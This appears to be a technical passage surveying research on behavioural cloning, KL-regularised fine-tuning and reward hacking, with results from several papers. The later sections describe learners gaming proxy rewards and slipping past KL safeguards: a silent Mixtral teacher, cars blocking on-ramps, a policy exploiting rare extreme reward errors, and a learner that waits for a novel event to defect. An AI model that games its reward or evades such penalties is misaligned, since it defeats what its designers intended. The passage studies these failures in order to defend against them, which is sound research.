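A good response may have positive probability under the clone and still be too rare to find. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure this with the coverage coefficient,

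C = max π\*(y|x)/π₀(y|x),

taken over all prompts x and responses y. In the table, C is 931 at β = 0.5, because the optimum gives response C 93.1% of the time and the clone 0.1%. The learner would have to sample about a thousand responses from the clone to see this one once.

The number of responses that somebody has to score can differ from the number that the computer has to generate. Online DPO, which only tries responses that its current policy happens to write, can need about C scores. XPO, which seeks out informative responses, needs a number of scores that doesn't depend on C, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that uses the model by sampling from it must generate about C responses, or about exp(R_max/β) if that is smaller, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Learning from a poor clone therefore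 doesn't have to require a lot of human feedback, but it can require too much computation to be practical.

Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs few scores and runs in time polynomial in C. It draws extra samples from the clone to narrow the search. They also prove that changing only the training objective, as XPO does, can't achieve both. These results cover policies that adjust the clone through a fixed set of features, like a language model in which only the last layer is trained.

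Long responses make C very large. If the clone gives each of 20 tokens half the probability that the optimal policy does, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, although the ratio for each token is only 2. Under further assumptions, if a learner can return to any prefix and try different continuations, its running time depends on the ratio per token rather than on C.

### When a standard clone is too narrow

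If an expert takes a useful action 5% of the time in some state, and the demonstrations visit that state 20 times, there's a 36% chance that the action never appears in the data. In that case, a clone that copies the observed frequencies gives the action probability zero, and neither practising with the clone nor penalising departures from it will bring the action back.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, prove that this can make fine-tuning fail. In their example, two environments differ only in what happens after an action that the clone never takes, so data collected by running the clone cannot distinguish them. They therefore want a starting policy that covers the expert, meaning that it gives every action at least some fixed fraction of the probability the expert gives it.

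Adding a little random noise in every state is one remedy, but the noise also causes mistakes in states where the data already show what to do. To keep the clone's performance guarantee, the amount of noise has to shrink as the number of demonstrations grows, even though some states may still be poorly covered. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead add randomness where the expert's behaviour is uncertain. If all possible expert policies are equally likely beforehand, the average policy given the data is

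π_post(a|s) = (visits to s with action a + 1)/(visits to s + A),

where A is the number of actions. With ten actions and 20 visits that all show the same choice, each of the other nine gets 3.3%. After 2,000 such visits, each gets 0.05%.

Following π_post directly would result in an undemonstrated action 30% of the time after 20 visits, so the method mixes a small share of π_post into the ordinary clone. The mixture keeps the clone's worst-case guarantee up to a constant factor. It needs roughly A + H times as many samples as the expert to produce a particular rare expert action, where H is the episode length. No method with the same performance guarantee can reduce this factor much below A.

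For robots, PostBC approximates the uncertainty with an ensemble. It trains many small networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predictions disagree in each state. It then adds noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and trains one clone on the result.

The next table shows average success rates on simulated tasks before and after a simple form of fine-tuning. The robot practises for 2,000 episodes, and a Q-function is trained on the successes and failures. The robot then samples several actions from its policy at each step and takes the one with the highest estimated Q-value.

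| Tasks | Clone before | Clone after | Equal noise everywhere, after | PostBC before | PostBC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero (16 tasks) | 22.2% | 36.3% | 47.6% | 23.5% | 63.4% |
| Robomimic Lift | 71.0% | 68.1% | 76.1% | 69.7% | 81.3% |
| Robomimic Square | 17.9% | 54.4% | 54.2% | 18.1% | 56.8% |

PostBC started at about the same level as the clone and improved more, although the difference on Square was small. Two fine-tuning methods, one that trains the policy itself and one that trains the noise it starts from, also benefited from PostBC and needed about half as many samples on some tasks. On a real robot arm, fine-tuning raised the number of successes in 20 attempts at putting a toy corn cob in a pot from 3 to 5 with the clone and from 7 to 13 with PostBC.

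Wagenmaker and colleagues tested whether PostBC helps because it collects better training data. On Lift, they trained a Q-function on data collected by the ordinary clone, then used it to choose among PostBC's actions, which gave a success rate of 82.7%. Training the Q-function on PostBC's data and choosing among the ordinary clone's actions gave only 29.4%. At least for this task, the benefit comes from having a wider range of actions to choose from at test time, which supports the emphasis on coverage.

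### References that are too sure off the data

A clone can also have too little variance in states that the demonstrations never reached, which destabilises fine-tuning when the clone is the reference policy. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained clones with the usual Gaussian policy network. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the variance was small near the demonstrations and even smaller away from them, where it should have been large, and it kept falling as training went on.

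If the learner's actions have mean m and standard deviation σ, and the reference's have m₀ and σ₀, the penalty is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + [σ² + (m − m₀)²]/(2σ₀²) − ½.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the means differ by 0.2. The penalty is 2 nats when σ₀ = 0.1, about 247 when σ₀ = 0.01 and about 25,000 when σ₀ = 0.001. The gradient also grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². When σ₀ is very small, the reward hardly matters, and training pulls the learner towards the clone's predictions in the states where they are least reliable.

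A lower limit on the variance would keep the numbers from growing without bound, but the reference would still have the same variance everywhere. Rudner and colleagues therefore use a Gaussian process as the reference, whose variance grows away from the data. They report much better results on walking and hand-manipulation tasks. Watson and colleagues, whose HetStat network has the same aim, note that a Gaussian process clone and a soft-optimal policy are both a kind of posterior. The clone uses the fit to the expert's actions as evidence, while the soft-optimal policy uses a critic's estimate of future reward, which accounts for the consequences of actions.

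### Does staying close limit harm?

An external reward rarely matches exactly what its designers want, so optimising it hard can produce bad behaviour that scores well, which researchers call reward hacking. A popular safeguard is to penalise the policy for diverging from a clone of human behaviour. People seldom do catastrophic things, so a policy that stays close to theirs should seldom do them either. The title of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) refers to this idea.

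The KL divergence gives some protection. An event that is impossible under the reference stays impossible, and making a rare event common increases the divergence. But the increase is smaller than one might expect. With a total limit of 1 nat, a policy can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million event to about 9.5%, and 0.1 nats is enough for 1.2%. The protection therefore depends on how small the total limit is and on whether the reward encourages harmful behavior within that limit.

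### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

Penalties for robots and other agents usually compare the two policies' action probabilities in each state the learner visits. In the road example, suppose the reference swerves 1% of the time and never climbs out of the ditch. If the learner swerves 5% of the time and otherwise matches it, the penalty is 0.041 nats per step on the road, but the ditch's share of discounted time rises from 8% to 31%.

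Now suppose the driver also honks the horn on 1% of its steps on the road, and honking doesn't affect the car's movement. The next table uses normalised occupancy measures to compare more honking with more swerving.

| Change from the reference | Action-level KL | Occupancy KL | Time in the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honks on 5% of steps | 0.038 | 0.038 | 8% |
| Swerves on 5% of steps | 0.028 | 0.243 | 31% |

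The action-level penalty is lower for swerving than for honking, because the swerving car spends more time in the ditch, where it does what the reference would do. The occupancy divergence also includes changes in which states the car visits, so it is more than six times as large for swerving.

As with the cloning loss, the occupancy KL is at most the action-level KL divided by 1 − γ, which gives a bound of 0.28 for the swerving car. A strong enough action-level penalty therefore limits the change in occupancy, but the strength needed depends on the horizon. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove that for any penalty based on an f-divergence between action probabilities, however it is rescaled, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalised objective but does worse than the reference policy. They fix the penalty first and then choose a discount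 factor close enough to 1 to make it fail.

#### A guarantee from occupancy measures

Laidlaw and colleagues call the reward used in training a proxy. They assume that it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward over the state-action pairs that the reference visits. Let J and J̃ be a policy's average true and proxy reward per discounted step, and let J₀ and J̃₀ be the same averages for the reference. The standard deviations of the two rewards over the reference's visits are σ and σ̃. Then any policy that visits only pairs the reference also visits satisfies

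(J − J₀)/σ ≥ (1/r) [(J̃ − J̃₀)/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)],

where χ² = Σ ρ²/ρ₀ − 1 compares the normalised occupancy measures of the learner and the reference.

The proof splits the proxy, in standardised units, into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder. The remainder has variance 1 − r² over the reference policy's visits. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the visits can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) χ²). Any gain in the proxy beyond that amount must come from the true reward.

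Suppose the true reward is 1 per step on the road, and a faulty proxy adds 10 for each swerve. Over the reference policy's visits, their correlation is 0.30. A car that always swerves immediately raises its average proxy reward from 1.01 to 1.10, but its average true reward falls from 0.92 to 0.10. For the car that swerves 5% of the time, the proxy gain is 0.025 standard deviations and the penalty term is 0.84, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the true reward improves.

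In some environments, no policy makes the right side of the bound positive, even though a policy better than the reference exists. Optimising the bound then prevents reward hacking but doesn't improve on the reference.

#### Five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, ORPO, estimates the ratio ρ/ρ₀ with a discriminator, much as GAIL does, and subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. They tested it with these proxies:

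- In a traffic simulator, a policy controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The proxy is average speed, and the true goal is short commutes. Without a penalty, the cars block an on-ramp so that traffic on the highway moves freely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy ignores some political costs.
- In a diabetes simulator, the policy gives insulin, and the proxy puts saving money on insulin ahead of the patient's health.
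- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.
- For a language model, the proxy is a small reward model and a larger one stands in for the truth.

The table lists median true rewards, where higher is better.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | Action-level KL | Occupancy χ² | Trained on true reward |
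|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in all five. The occupancy penalty made the largest difference for glucose, where giving slightly too little insulin at each step eventually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. The action-level penalty gave no improvement over the reference for glucose.

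For the language model, the last penalty is an action-level χ². Action-level and occupancy-level penalties are equivalent when the model writes a single response, because the prompt is the only state and the response is the only action. If each token counts as an action instead, the two KL penalties still agree up to a constant factor, because the prefixes form a tree. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter once language models train on long conversations or use tools.

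The results depend partly on a good choice of penalty strength. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best strength, judged by true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. However, the occupancy penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, so a designer has a better chance of picking a suitable one. The type of occupancy also matters, since in traffic a χ² penalty on states alone reached only −2.18, worse than the action-level KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition of a correlated proxy.

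### Rare, extreme reward errors

Even with the right comparison between policies, the KL divergence fails as an anchor if the reward is occasionally enormously wrong. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the training reward as true value plus error. The outcome depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls as their size grows. The error has a heavy tail if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

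Suppose a policy raises the probability that its reward exceeds t to 10/t and otherwise acts like the reference. Its average reward rises by at least 10, whatever t is. The next table shows the policy's divergence from the reference for a heavy tail, where the reference's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and for a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

| t | New probability of exceeding t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail | χ², heavy tail |
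|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 | 100 million |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no KL divergence by choosing rarer and more extreme rewards. If those rewards are caused by errors, the true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They add that KL penalties on occupancy measures have the same weakness.

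A χ² penalty blocks this route, as the last column shows. By the inequality behind Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem, the average reward can't rise by more than √χ² times the reward's standard deviation under the reference. The penalty therefore works whenever that standard deviation is finite, which is true for all but the heaviest-tailed rewards.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with one of them, and most of the score distributions were close to normal. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average reward would have risen by only about 0.02.

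Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises true value without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and if true value has no upper limit. But in earlier experiments, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, because responses that exploit a reward model also tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human preferences has worked. Capping the reward would prevent the extreme case, but it can distort the goal, for example by training a trading program to ignore very large losses.

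### Imitators that can't rule things out

So far the reference has been the behaviour that the designers trust, but in practice it is a model of that behaviour. Cohen and colleagues point out that an accurate clone and a strict penalty together don't keep the learner close to the expert, because cloning controls the forward divergence while the penalty controls the reverse divergence. If the clone sometimes swerves and the expert never does, a learner identical to the clone incurs no penalty, yet its reverse divergence from the expert is infinite.

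Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages over every computable hypothesis about the expert and gives simpler ones more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the demonstrations, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, then predicts that the expert will maximise the reward. Both fit the demonstrations equally well, so the imitator can't rule out the second. If the second takes Δ more bits to describe, its weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the first. A learner can therefore wait for the event and switch to near-optimal behaviour for a one-off penalty of roughly Δ bits.

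Suppose no demonstration includes a flooded road, and the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that the expert always accelerates into floods. A learner that always accelerates into floods then incurs a total KL penalty of at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, however long the flood lasts. Each time the car accelerates, the imitator gives the hypothesis more weight, so accelerating again adds a smaller penalty. The total stays bounded because the imitator takes the history into account, as a language model does. With a memoryless clone, the learner would incur a penalty of 6.9 nats at every step.

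More demonstrations help by making simple unprecedented events rarer, but they help very slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

#### A silent teacher

They tested part of the argument with the language model Mixtral. The model wrote a conversation between a teacher and a student, and reinforcement learning trained the teacher to get replies with positive sentiment. The policy's KL divergence was limited to 10 or 20 nats per episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the sentiment model scored each empty reply at a middling 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after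 which Mixtral predicted more of them.

GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat policy's in 85%. In longer conversations, the share of empty replies stayed about the same or rose, even though the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence over an episode. Ten nats corresponds to behavior the reference would show in about one of every 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that real teachers fall silent even that often.

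The experiment shows that a learner can shift a model into a simple pattern that people rarely follow, with only a small penalty for diverging from the cloned policy. It doesn't show a policy waiting for an unprecedented event, or that the best policies are generally simple. Cohen and colleagues say that present systems are too weak to test the full theorem.

#### Asking for help

Rudner and colleagues and Wagenmaker and colleagues want a clone to give many actions some probability where it lacks data. Cohen and colleagues show that a learner with a bad reward can exploit this. They propose giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the expert assigns to it. The probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

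Suppose two plausible hypotheses are equally likely, one that the expert brakes at a flood 90% of the time and accelerates 10% of the time, and the other that it always brakes. An ordinary Bayesian imitator accelerates 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator brakes 90% of the time, asks for help 10% of the time and never accelerates. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator gives no action a higher probability than the expert does. A penalty for diverging from this imitator is therefore at least as strict as a penalty for diverging from the expert.

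The imitator comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which bounds the imitator's divergence from the expert over t steps by a quantity that grows like t^(2/3), so the average per step shrinks. The imitator also asks for help less often over time. But the method requires far too much computation to run, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation to test. An ensemble might be a starting point for one. Where its members disagree, PostBC widens the range of actions, whereas a pessimistic imitator would narrow it and ask for help. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that its members cover every relevant possibility.
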